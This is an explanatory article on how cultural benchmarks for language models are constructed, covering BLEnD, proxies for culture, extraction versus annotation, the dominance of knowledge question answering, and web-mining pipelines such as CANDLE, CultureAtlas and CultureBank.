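# How Cultural Benchmarks for Language Models Are Built: Knowledge Extraction, Annotation and the Prevalence of Question Answering

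## What a cultural benchmark is and two ways to build one

A cultural benchmark is a set of test items meant to measure how well a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) handles the knowledge, norms or practices of particular groups of people. Researchers compare the model's replies with the answers they count as correct and report a score, often one for each country or language. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen models on questions about everyday life. On average, the models got 79% right for the United States in English and 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic. The researchers attribute much of this gap to training data, because models learn mainly from English text that reflects Western life, and a lot of ordinary knowledge, such as what people keep in their backyards, is online only for a few well-documented regions.

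*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. A cultural benchmark has the same parts, but when the phenomenon is "knowledge of Indonesian culture", it is much less clear what the task should contain.

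### What an item contains

An item is one unit of the test. It consists of a question or scenario, the answer counted as correct (the gold answer), any other accepted wordings and, in multiple-choice tests, the wrong options (distractors). Annotators are the people who write, answer or check items. BLEnD, which covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, is a good example of how these parts are combined.

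Myung and colleagues started from 500 question templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They replaced "your country" with a country's name, and native speakers translated the questions. Five people from the country then each gave up to three short answers, or replied that they didn't know or that the question didn't apply to their culture. One or two local reviewers removed answers that made no sense and merged variants, so that votes for "go to bed" and "sleep" were counted together.

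This material yields two kinds of item. In the short-answer version, a reply is correct if it matches any of the answers people gave. In the multiple-choice version, the answer with the most votes becomes the gold answer, and the three distractors are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question. Answering well therefore requires knowing what small children eat in the country in question, not just what they eat in general.

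On average, the most popular answer drew 3.16 of the five votes. The gold answer to a cultural question is therefore often the choice of a small local majority, and someone from the country could reasonably give a different one.

### From "culture" to something testable

Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none of them explicitly defined the word. In practice, the choice of dataset determined what "culture" meant. Adilazuarda and colleagues call these measurable stand-ins "proxies of culture". A demographic proxy identifies the group, such as a country, language, religion or age group. A semantic proxy identifies the part of life, such as food, kinship or values. Every study uses both. In the snack question, the country is the demographic proxy and food is the semantic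 one.

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a survey of natural language processing (NLP) by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, describes culture as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that emerge and change as people in a society interact. This definition seems reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone would write a test item from it. The survey's example of cultural knowledge, whether tofu pudding is sweet or salty by default, is far easier to use. In China it is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north, so a benchmark builder who has picked "China" as the group has no single gold answer to record.

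In practice the group is nearly always a place or a language. Adilazuarda and colleagues counted 37 papers that used a region, 35 that used a language and 17 that used both. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, a survey of 378 papers, found language as the main proxy in 72.8%, a country or region in 22.2%, and anything else in only 5%. (The larger share for language may owe something to scope, since the newer survey takes in work on translation, where language is the natural unit.)

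Convenience explains much of this. As *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out, every question is written in some language, whereas someone has to specify the asker's beliefs or health system. Yet a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. The annotation guide for *ExCAM* (2026), a project on metrics of cultural awareness, goes further and counts a text as culture-related if a reader can infer which group it concerns. Even a mathematics question can qualify. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) accepts that proxies are partly unavoidable, but warns that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while testing one narrow part of culture, such as trivia.

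### Who decides the questions

After a builder chooses a group and a topic, someone must decide which questions to include. *Culture Cartography* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2025) divides existing benchmarks by who makes that decision.

Knowledge extraction draws on what people already know and have expressed. Researchers take a description of a custom from a Wikipedia article, a forum post or an interview and turn it into a test, often with a model's help. In traditional annotation, the questions are set before any member of the cultural group is involved. Annotators answer them but have no say in the topics.

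Ziems and colleagues see a weakness in each method. Extracted knowledge tends to be salient, meaning that members of the group share it and care about it. But a model may already have learned it, in which case the test items reveal no gap. The items or their source text may also be in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Extraction from the web works only for cultures with a large presence there. Interviews avoid that last problem, but interviewers have no particular way to steer towards what models haven't learned. Researchers can choose fixed questions that are hard for models, but a hard question may concern something that almost nobody in the group cares about.

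BLEnD provides some evidence for the charge against fixed questions. Its builders recorded an average of about one "I don't know" per question, and nearly two in Northern Nigeria. The rate was higher for sports and holidays, which the builders think is probably because some questions concerned sports or holidays that few people in the country follow. Not knowing an answer suggests, but doesn't prove, that the topic is unimportant. There is less evidence for the charge that extracted items are too easy. Ziems and colleagues compared model-generated answers with annotated ones but had no set extracted from web text, so for web extraction the claim remains a plausible argument.

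Researchers can ask people directly about salience. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) draws on free-text replies from people in nine countries, including Indonesia, about which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. Vote counts like BLEnD's show only whether people share an answer, since five people can name the same snack without any of them thinking it matters.

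It would be easy to read the distinction as people against machines, and that would be a mistake. The line runs by who decides the questions, and it makes no difference whether anyone used a language model along the way. Ziems and colleagues sort the common cases like this:

| How the items come about | Class |
|---|---|
| A model distils knowledge from Wikipedia, television or social media | Extraction |
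| Researchers interview members of the group and structure what they say | Extraction |
| A model generates whole items, and people prune and validate them | Extraction |
| A model writes the questions, and people answer them | Annotation |
| Researchers take questions from social media, and people answer them | Annotation |
| Experts write the questions, and other people answer them | Annotation |
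| People play a game built around fixed seed topics | Annotation |

Items generated entirely by a model fit awkwardly under extraction, since no member of the cultural group chose the topic. The grouping makes sense if we treat the model's output as knowledge that people wrote down and the model learned. Annotators then remove unsuitable items rather than answer questions. Still, the distinction is unclear enough that Ziems and colleagues cite one benchmark, OMGEval, as an example of both methods.

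Other surveys classify datasets differently. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by where the data came from and how much of the work was automatic. It lists NormBank, a collection of social norms, as manually created by crowdworkers, while Ziems and colleagues cite it as a case of annotators responding to model-written questions. The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different steps of the work. Chakraborty and colleagues reviewed 320 papers that introduced datasets and found that builders rarely rely on one method. A typical team gathers local books or websites, then has people write questions from them or check the results. "Extraction" and "annotation" are therefore often better as names for steps than for whole benchmarks.

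### One custom, two routes

At Eid al-Fitr, the festival that ends Ramadan, Indonesian elders give small sums of money to children and younger relatives, usually as new banknotes in envelopes. Ziems and colleagues use this custom, which they call *salam tempel* or *duit lebaran*, as an example.

Suppose an Indonesian writer describes the custom in a blog post, and a benchmark team uses a model to turn the description into a test item: what do Indonesian elders put in the envelopes they give children at Eid? The gold answer is money, and "new banknotes" also counts. With this method, called extraction, the custom is in the test because the writer thought it worth describing, and nobody on the team needs to have heard of it. The item is weak, though, because a model with no information about Indonesia would probably guess money. Asking for the custom's name would be harder, unless the blog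 post was in the training data, in which case the model may have memorized the answer.

Now suppose the team fixes its questions first, including one about Christmas gifts for children. Ziems and colleagues imagine a model proposing such a question to an annotator from Java who, like most people on the island, is Muslim. In their proposed mixed method, she can rewrite the question. Under traditional annotation, she can only answer it as best she can or skip it, so the envelopes never enter the benchmark.

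A broader template, about what children receive on the country's biggest holiday, would include them. But if four of five annotators write "money", that becomes the gold answer, and the elders, the envelopes and the new notes are lost. The team couldn't ask about *salam tempel* by name in a benchmark like BLEnD, whose builders removed questions that could apply to only one country so that they could put the same questions to everyone. This makes the results easier to compare across countries, but it excludes the questions an Indonesian might have thought of first.

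### Coverage, construct validity and cost

Three standards help in choosing between methods. One is coverage, the range of groups, languages and topics that a benchmark represents. Coverage is uneven across the field. Among papers that use language as a proxy for culture and study at most ten groups, Chakraborty and colleagues found that over half include English and about a third include Chinese, while all but nine of the 113 languages appear fewer than 20 times. A benchmark can also cover many countries but sample few people in each. BLEnD reaches 16 countries and regions, but typically with five people per question, sometimes from the same locality. Ziems and colleagues covered only Indonesia and Nigeria, but their 19 Indonesian annotators came from 13 ethnolinguistic groups. Which coverage is better depends on whether one wants to know about Indonesians in general or about a particular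 group, such as the Dayak of Borneo.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Cultural knowledge is one such construct. In BLEnD, models did better on questions about Ethiopia in English than in Amharic. Ethiopian customs don't change with the language of the question, so the Amharic score partly measures how well the models handle Amharic, as well as their knowledge of Ethiopia.

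Validity also depends on which questions are in the test. Bean and colleagues define content validity as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the phenomenon. A test of Indonesian culture with only food questions would lack content validity even if every gold answer were right. Salience matters too, because the questions need to cover what is important in the culture. Only 53.4% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence of construct validity. For cultural benchmarks, outside researchers sometimes do these checks. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), for example, audits what the score on NormAd, a benchmark of cultural adaptability, measures.

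Building a cultural benchmark takes money, time and access to people who know the culture. Liu and colleagues note that datasets of cultural concepts are often small because annotation is expensive. BLEnD, for example, has 500 templates, and getting answers from five people in each of 16 places requires about 40,000 responses, before any translation or review. If each response took a minute, at the $20 an hour that Ziems and colleagues paid their annotators, the responses would cost around $13,000, and each further country would add about $800. Many research groups can afford that, but finding the annotators can be harder. For eight of the 16 places, Myung and colleagues could not find suitable annotators through crowdsourcing platforms and had to recruit them directly. For North Korea, they could not fully meet their own rule that annotators should have spent more than half their lives in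 the country.

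## Why most cultural benchmarks ask knowledge questions

BLEnD's question about preschool snacks tests knowledge of a fact about a place. Ziems and colleagues describe this kind of knowledge question answering as the most common way to benchmark the cultural competence of general-purpose models. They cite a survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues in support, but that survey and the other large ones counted something else.

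### What the surveys counted

Adilazuarda and colleagues sorted papers by topic. Of the 55 papers that dealt with a particular part of life, 25 concerned emotions and values, so facts about food or festivals were hardly in the majority. The survey does support a claim about form. Most of the papers put a question to the model, with or without naming a culture, and compared the reply with known answers. One example asks whether people in a given country think it justifiable to claim government benefits to which they aren't entitled. The topic is values, but the form is the same as in the snack question. (Since it asks what "people in" a country believe, it is arguably a knowledge question too.)

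Liu and colleagues sorted 127 publications by element of culture. Their table lists 15 papers under knowledge, 19 under norms and morals, and 23 under bias. Knowledge is not the largest class, but the survey covers many kinds of resources, including word lists for detecting bias. Pawar and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and divide text benchmarks into eight domains. Academic knowledge and commonsense knowledge together have about 50 entries. The survey charts answer formats only for these two domains, so the chart can't show how knowledge questions compare with the other six domains.

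*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it counts only evaluation datasets. Of its 105 datasets, 59 cover social and political relations, 49 speech and language, 19 food and drink, and 9 emotions and values. (A dataset can fall under several headings.) That last share is much smaller than 25 papers out of 55, probably partly because many studies of values reuse the same few questionnaires and so add papers without adding datasets. The field has also changed quickly, with 74 of the 105 datasets dating from 2024 or later.

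Two reviews don't supply the missing figure either. Binegde and Zhang (2026) take knowledge as their starting point in *Exploring cultural commonsense in multilingual large language models*. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Hire Your Anthropologist!* that most of the 20 benchmarks they picked by hand treat culture as knowledge or as preference, but they don't claim that the 20 are representative.

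Question answering is the dominant format for cultural benchmarks, and knowledge is one of their most common topics. Knowledge may well be the most common topic among recent benchmarks, but the usual claim that most benchmarks test it is based on impression rather than a measured share.

### What else a benchmark could ask

Values questionnaires are the best-established alternative to knowledge questions. A 2024 study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, discussed in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), used 30 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. It compared models' answers with those of human respondents, grouped by gender, education, social class and age. Models' answers to such questions can be unstable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested 12 models and found that measurement noise exceeded the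 differences between models in 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs (42%).

Other benchmarks ask for judgments of acceptability. NormAd, for instance, presents everyday etiquette scenarios from 75 countries and asks whether the behaviour is acceptable.

Free writing restricts a model's answers less. Pawar and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Watts and colleagues gave 30 models long-form prompts in 10 Indian languages, then had people and language models compare the answers in pairs. The study used only 20 prompts, while BLEnD has 500 templates. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) proposes having models interpret cultural references in literature. Scholars who disagree about what a passage means can still recognize a well-supported reading.

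Finally, a benchmark can imitate a conversation in which culture matters but isn't the subject. In *CCBENCH* (2026), an invented person asks a health question and hints that they follow or avoid a cultural norm. A good reply adapts its advice to that preference. The model therefore has to notice the hints and not assume that everyone from a culture follows its customs.

All of these are feasible, yet benchmark builders often ask for facts instead. Six causes are plausible, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

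### General-purpose models

Ziems and colleagues link the dominance of knowledge questions to what they call the "task-agnostic paradigm". Earlier language systems typically did one job, such as translating or flagging hate speech, and a cultural test had them do that job on material from another culture. Chatbots have no single job, but any of them can answer a question without further training, so a benchmark builder doesn't have to decide what the model is for.

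The arrival of chatbots helps to explain why cultural tests stopped being tied to particular tasks, though this is an inference about the field and not a reason that builders give for their own designs. The timing fits, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and Wu and colleagues found 10 datasets from that year, 20 from 2023 and 74 from 2024 onwards. But these numbers include tests of every kind, and the arrival of chatbots doesn't explain why so many cultural tests became questions with short answers. It could just as easily have led builders to test conversation, which is what people use chatbots for.

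Benchmarks could also return to testing tasks. Wu and colleagues recommend building them for particular applications. For example, a benchmark for a retail system would test knowledge of consumer behaviour, and one for customer service would test communication styles.

### Answers that a program can mark

*CulturALL* (2026) states that it asks for short answers to make evaluation easier. Its 2,610 scenario-based items from 51 regions make it more ambitious than a quiz, but it still told models to answer in as few words as possible. A language model then scored the replies automatically by comparing each one with the gold answer.

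Knowledge questions are attractive because marking answers by hand would take so long at the scale of current tests. *MSQA* (2026) put 1,064 questions to 21 models five times each, for a total of 111,720 answers. If a person needed one minute per answer, marking them all would take about 1,860 hours, roughly a working year. Multiple choice removes even the need to read a reply. For models whose weights are public, *Macaron* (2026) scored the probabilities that the model assigned to the options.

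Open answers are much harder to mark. For CCBench, two people judged 50 responses and agreed on 74% of them. GPT-5.2, the language model that did the marking, agreed with one person on 64% and with the other on 62%. The builders call their method a robust proxy for human judgment, which seems generous, since raw agreement includes agreement by chance. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) instead argues for human evaluation as the gold standard, which avoids the need for a proxy but costs more.

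AlKhamissi and colleagues also trace the field's design habits to a drive for scale and for what researchers can quantify, but they are describing other people's motives. The CulturALL instruction is stronger evidence because the benchmark's builders explain their own choice, though they explain only why they wanted short answers, not why they chose the subject.

Values questionnaires also have fixed options, and a program can count the answers just as easily. But people within a country openly disagree about values, so it is less clear which answer a program should accept. In Wu and colleagues' collection, only three datasets compare a model with the whole spread of human answers, and all three concern emotions and values. The other 102 test mainly for the dominant pattern, typically by measuring accuracy. Builders thus tend to allow for disagreement about values but treat customs as settled,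 even though BLEnD's annotators often disagreed about ordinary facts.

The pressure to use short answers may be easing. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes essay questions and uses an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct. If such judges become reliable enough, the difficulty of marking open answers will be a weaker reason to avoid them.

### One format for every country

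Builders also say they want comparable results. Macaron applies the same 100 templates to 20 countries, in multiple-choice and true/false form. Each item exists in English and in the local language, which the builders say lets them separate the effects of language, cultural grounding and type of reasoning. BLEnD excluded single-country questions to keep its results comparable.

Free writing is awkward to use in cultural benchmarks. Two essays about weddings, one Romanian and one Korean, may differ in so many ways that a difference in their scores is hard to interpret.

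The wish to compare countries helps to explain why benchmark builders prefer fixed questions to conversation, but not why they would prefer facts to values. People in many countries answer the same questions about their values in the World Values Survey, so a benchmark built from it can also compare countries.

### From statements to questions

A sentence such as "elders give children money at Eid" is easy to turn into a test item by removing the last piece of information and asking for it.

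Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) show in *Daisy* that knowledge questions can be produced in a few steps. They looked up each work in the 2006 Danish Culture Canon on Wikipedia and had a language model write questions from the page. People then approved or corrected every question and answer, which left 741 pairs. Working on a larger scale, Zhang and colleagues extracted between about 2,500 and 3,500 pieces of knowledge per culture and language for Spanish-speaking and Chinese culture. They produced around 11,000 items from each collection, or three to four per piece of knowledge.

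Zhang and colleagues say they automated the work because manual annotation is expensive and hard to extend to new cultures. They don't say they chose questions because statements convert into them easily. This is an inference, and there are two reasons to doubt that it explains much. First, statements about norms also convert into other tests. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have automatically turned collections of norms into inference tasks, in which a model must work out what follows from a situation. Second, BLEnD consists of knowledge questions even though its builders extracted nothing from existing texts. Easy conversion probably makes knowledge benchmarks larger and more numerous, but builders who start from people's own answers often end up with the same kind of test.

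### Exams and quizzes as models

Many cultural benchmarks are based on tests that weren't about culture. The most influential is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test that draws on practice exams in subjects from law to physics. Because much of its content concerns the United States, researchers elsewhere made their own versions. Pawar and colleagues list seven, for Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Persian and Turkish. All seven kept the multiple-choice format, and most use questions from local exams and teaching materials.

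In this family the inheritance is beyond doubt, since the builders put it in the names. It also had a cost. Exams test what schools teach, and a physics question is much the same in Seoul as in Chicago. Pawar and colleagues give the share of culture-specific questions for four of the seven:

| Benchmark | Questions that are culture-specific |
|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 57.7% |
| IndoMMLU | 46% |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | about 25% |
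| KMMLU (Korean) | 20.4% |

A high overall score on KMMLU could therefore come mostly from general knowledge. Anyone who wants to use it as a cultural test has to select the fifth of its questions that are relevant.

MSQA, by contrast, follows SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited SimpleQA and found that every question depends on English-language archives for its evidence, so a custom that people know only by word of mouth, or have written about only in Igbo, could not qualify. They also found that 2.7% of the items, or about 117 questions, come from one contributor's interest in the founding dates of places in Colombia, which makes the coverage of the Global South look better than it is. MSQA keeps the short factual format, but its questions are natively sourced and asked in the native language.

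Inherited question formats explain the exam-based benchmarks and the descendants of SimpleQA well, but they explain less about benchmarks like BLEnD, whose questions about backyards and snacks don't resemble exam questions.

### Rankings

A leaderboard needs a number to rank models by. MSQA covers five areas of culture, from collective memory to social customs, but uses a single score for its main ranking. Its stated reason for the formula is that it rewards correct answers while penalizing both wrong answers and too many refusals. This reason explains the scoring rule, but it doesn't show that MSQA uses factual questions in order to produce a ranking.

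Shared tasks, competitions in which research teams work on the same test data, create a similar incentive. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a system entered in one such competition, which used multiple-choice questions from BLEnD. Organizers who must mark many entries have good reason to reuse a benchmark with stored answers, and each reuse makes the format more familiar. This explanation is plausible, but it is again an inference about incentives.

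A ranking needs a number, but the number doesn't have to come from factual questions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by letting people vote on replies to whatever they choose to ask, with no gold answers. It has cultural problems of its own, though. Zahra and colleagues found that 76.3% of prompts in a sample of 600 conversations were in English. Stored answers make a ranking cheap and repeatable because replies can be marked automatically.

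Of the six causes, automatic marking and comparability are the best supported by benchmark builders' own statements, and the influence of MMLU is clear from the tests. The roles of general-purpose models, easy conversion and leaderboards are reasonable guesses. The evidence does not show how much each cause contributed.

### The case for asking about knowledge

Builders have a good reason besides convenience to ask about knowledge.

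A model has to know about a custom to take it into account, and the simplest way to test for that knowledge is to ask a direct question. Wu and colleagues give an example from Taiwan, where the phrase for giving someone a clock sounds like a phrase for sending someone off to their death, so many people consider clocks unsuitable as presents. If a clock manufacturer asks for help with a Taiwanese advertising campaign, a model that doesn't know about the taboo may suggest selling clocks as gifts, even if it is generally polite and helpful. It could search the web, but only if something prompted it to check.

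Errors in such a test are also checkable. If a benchmark marks "clocks make good gifts" as wrong, anyone who doubts the gold answer can ask people in Taiwan. If a model gives an unusual answer to a values questionnaire, it may be unclear whether the model holds an unusual position, misread the scale or would answer differently tomorrow. Builders can check their own items in the same way. Two annotators per culture inspected samples of CultureScope's test items and judged at least 99% of them sound. (They were checking that question, answer and source text agreed, which is easier than establishing that the source was right.)

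Asking about knowledge separately can also help diagnose a model's weaknesses. The Igbo benchmark tested models on Igbo culture in both English and Igbo. Most models already lacked cultural knowledge in English, and this gap didn't get significantly worse in Igbo. The decline in Igbo was mainly in the quality of the language and its fit to the situation. A developer who saw only one overall score might try to fix the wrong problem. According to the same paper, however, multiple-choice formats let pattern-matching pass for understanding, so its results support testing knowledge but not the usual multiple-choice format.

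Ordinary facts are also worth testing. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tests what models know about films, songs and public events, on the grounds that these are part of everyday cultural knowledge. It states explicitly that it doesn't test whether a model understands norms or shares a worldview. Limiting the claim this way makes a knowledge benchmark easier to defend, because critics who object that culture is not trivia are usually objecting to the larger claim that a high score amounts to cultural competence.

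The argument is stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. If a model gets the clock question wrong in a language it handles well, there is reason to expect bad advice. If it gets the question right, it may still fail to apply the taboo when the subject is advertising, or apply it to every customer in Taiwan, including those who don't care about it. Liu and colleagues note that models' answers to direct questions don't always match their behaviour in conversation. A single question can test whether a model can state the taboo, but to test whether it uses that knowledge, a benchmark builder needs a request that doesn't mention the taboo and a reliable way to grade the advice.

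## Extracting cultural knowledge from existing texts

To write a thousand questions like the one about clocks in Taiwan, a benchmark builder first needs a thousand customs. People have already described many customs in writing, and a program can collect these descriptions. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) presents CANDLE, a system that did this for a large part of the English-language web.

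CANDLE is a collection of 1.1 million sentences about 386 countries, regions, religions and occupations, sorted into 60,000 groups of similar sentences. Nguyen and colleagues built it to give chatbots background knowledge, not as a benchmark. But extracting a benchmark from the web takes much the same steps, and they recorded how much text each step removed.

### Finding customs in a web crawl

The input was C4, a cleaned copy of a web crawl with 365 million English articles. CANDLE processes it in six steps.

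It first finds sentences that mention one of the chosen groups (subject detection). For countries, it combines a program that recognizes names of places and nationalities with a list of alternative names, so that "the States" counts as the United States. This step is deliberately broad because later steps can remove a bad sentence but can't recover a missed one.

The next step keeps only general statements. "Germans like their currywurst" is general, while "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" is one person's experience. CANDLE separates the two with 27 hand-written rules about wording and grammar, which come from an earlier project on general knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues dropped some of these rules where they would have excluded useful cultural statements. One rejects sentences that begin with words like "the", such as "The Chinese use chopsticks to eat their food". Another rejects sentences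 whose main verb is in the past tense, which would exclude many descriptions of old traditions.

CANDLE then sorts the sentences by topic, using textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It gives a model trained on this task a candidate sentence and a hypothesis such as "This text is about food". The probability that the hypothesis follows serves as the probability that the sentence is about food. This saves the builders from labelling thousands of training examples for every topic. To improve precision, they added counter-labels, which are topics outside the collection's scope, such as politics and business. A sentence *s* counts as being about topic *F* if

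P(*s* is about *F*) ≥ 0.5, and P(*s* is about *G*) ≤ 0.3 for every counter-label *G*.

Suppose a sentence about German beer exports scores 0.8 for drinks and 0.6 for business. It passes the first test but fails the second, so CANDLE rejects it. A sentence about a beer festival could pass under both drinks and traditions, since CANDLE allows these topics to overlap.

Many of the remaining sentences make the same claim, such as "Fried rice is a popular Chinese dish" and "Fried rice is a famous dish from China". CANDLE turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups sentences with similar lists into clusters. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, writes a one-sentence summary of each cluster. The fifth step, concept extraction, picks out words and short phrases, such as "miso soup", that occur in more than 60% of a cluster's sentences, so that people can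 browse the collection by concept.

Finally, CANDLE ranks the clusters by the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1. Frequency depends on how many sentences the cluster contains, compared with other clusters for the same country and topic. Specificity is the share of nouns in the summary. Relevance is the average topic probability from the entailment step. Distinctiveness is more complicated, because it compares a cluster *c* with every country's clusters on the same topic:

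IDF(*c*) = Σ size(*c′*) ÷ Σ [size(*c′*) × σ(*c*, *c′*)]

Both sums run over all the clusters *c′* on that topic, and size is the number of sentences. The term σ(*c*, *c′*) is 1 if the two summaries have a similarity of at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. CANDLE masks country names before comparing the summaries, so that only the claims count. For food, for example, the numerator is the number of sentences about food, and the denominator is the number that make roughly the same claim as *c* about any country. CANDLE takes the logarithm of the result and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

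Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200,000 sentences about food, and 10,000 of them say that some country's food is good. That claim gets a value of 20. A dish that appears in only 50 sentences, all about one country, gets 4,000. The formula gives low values to empty statements like "Chinese food is good", as Nguyen and colleagues intended.

Scoring for distinctiveness also penalizes customs that several countries share. With the country masked, "elders give children money at Eid" reads the same for Indonesia as for Malaysia or Egypt, so it would score low for distinctiveness however much Indonesians care about it. Distinctiveness is only a quarter of the total score, and favoring it may even be useful in a test meant to tell cultures apart, but the most distinctive customs aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to the people who live there.

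After ranking, CANDLE applies a last set of filters, including about 200 text patterns that one person wrote in a day. These catch restaurant advertisements ("the menu") and animals named after places ("German Shepherd"). For the 196 countries and the topic of food, the numbers fell like this:

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Input | 8 billion sentences |
| Subject detection | 300 million sentences |
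| Filter for general statements | 13 million sentences |
| Topic classification | 769,000 sentences |
| Clustering | 42,000 clusters |
| Ranking and final filters | about 8,800 clusters |

The final filters discard clusters in which concept extraction found no concepts, though the extraction step itself removes nothing. Only about one sentence in 10,000 reached clustering. The final 8,800 clusters average about 45 per country, which isn't many for a country's entire food culture, and the average doesn't show how few the least documented countries got.

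### Are the statements true?

Nguyen and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, to rate samples of the output. Three workers rated each statement as 0 (no), 1 (ambiguous) or 2 (yes). For plausibility, they judged whether the statement is generally true, and could search the web if they didn't know. Plausibility scores averaged 1.50 for statements about the United States, China, India, Germany and France, and 1.25 for statements drawn from all 196 countries.

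Moving from well-documented countries to the rest of the world may explain part of this, but the two samples were also drawn differently. The five-country sample was 100 statements taken at random. The other had 100 statements for each of five topics, so clothing counted as much as food, although CANDLE's geographical collection has about ten times as many clusters on food as on clothing. The mix of topics matters because ratings vary by topic. In a separate round of ratings for countries, food averaged 1.23 and drinks 1.40.

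The raters' backgrounds may also have affected the scores. Nguyen and colleagues note that workers on the platform come mostly from the United States and India, which are two of the five countries in the smaller sample. A worker who has never heard of a Bhutanese dish may rate a true statement about it "ambiguous". Agreement among workers was also only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.26 for plausibility (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). A third sample, drawn from all of CANDLE's geographical subjects, including continents, regions and US states, averaged 1.52, slightly higher than the 1.50 for the five countries. The drop from 1.50 to 1.25 is therefore weak evidence of how much worse extraction gets for poorly documented countries, though it very likely does get somewhat worse.

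The same workers said whether they had heard of each statement before. This is the closest the evaluation comes to testing salience, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves compare the two. But the workers were mostly American and Indian, so whether they had heard of a custom in Chad reflects their own knowledge rather than the custom's salience there. Testing whether extracted knowledge about Chad is salient, as Ziems and colleagues suppose, would require asking people in Chad.

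### Starting from a different source

CANDLE draws on the English-language web as a whole. Other projects use narrower sources, which changes the kind of knowledge they collect.

Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, built the CultureAtlas dataset from Wikipedia. They began with pages on each country's holidays, dining etiquette, education and similar topics, then followed links up to two steps away. They also took the versions of these pages in each culture's main language and translated them into English. The result was 41,000 pages with 907,000 sentences, of which 127,000, or about one in seven, were general statements about culture. CANDLE's figure of one in 10,000 is for a single topic, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but an encyclopedia is clearly a much denser source. From the 127,000, Fung and colleagues selected 21,000 statements that could help somebody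 avoid breaking a norm, and set aside 10,000 items for testing.

CultureAtlas also records who a statement applies to, with fields for region, ethnicity, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation. Fung and colleagues give the example of red envelopes at Chinese New Year. People in Beijing and Shanghai give large sums to a few close relatives, while people in Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong give small sums to many acquaintances. As with tofu pudding, "China" is too broad a group for a single gold answer. The dataset covers 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups, but 10,000 test items would average only about four per group even if every item named a group.

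Wikipedia's editors work by consensus, which keeps the text clean but leaves out much of everyday life. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore built *CultureBank* from social media. They collected 34,000 TikTok posts and 720,000 English comments under the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock. They used models to pick out the comments about culture and break them into fields such as the group, the setting and the behaviour. They then clustered them, much as CANDLE does, and kept clusters with at least five comments. This gave about 12,000 statements, and the same method gave another 11,000 from Reddit.

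CultureBank records disagreement by giving each statement an agreement level, which is the share of comments in its cluster that agree with it. In South Africa, for instance, some people are annoyed at having to work out prices and taxes separately, and others don't see the problem. An encyclopedia probably wouldn't mention this. The agreement level only covers people who chose to comment, so a level of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of South Africans agree.

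Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) built *CaLMQA* from questions that people had already asked on web forums. They wanted culturally specific questions that need an answer of a paragraph or more. Hired crowdworkers found suitable forums in their native languages and copied out questions with other users' answers, though for some languages the researchers did this themselves. This produced 923 questions in 11 languages, including English and Hungarian. Unlike CANDLE and CultureAtlas, *CaLMQA* has the advantage of using questions that somebody wanted answered. *NativQA* also starts from native speakers' queries, and its dataset has about 64,000 manually annotated question-answer pairs in seven languages.

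For another 12 languages, including Afar, Fijian and Kirundi, there was too little on the web to collect, so Arora and colleagues hired 29 native speakers to write 548 questions. The questions for over half of CaLMQA's languages were therefore written for the dataset rather than extracted from existing texts. Except in Kirundi, these questions have no reference answers, because collecting them would have cost too much. The published version, by Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), is far larger, with 51,700 questions, but it has the same division between languages with busy forums and languages that need hired writers.

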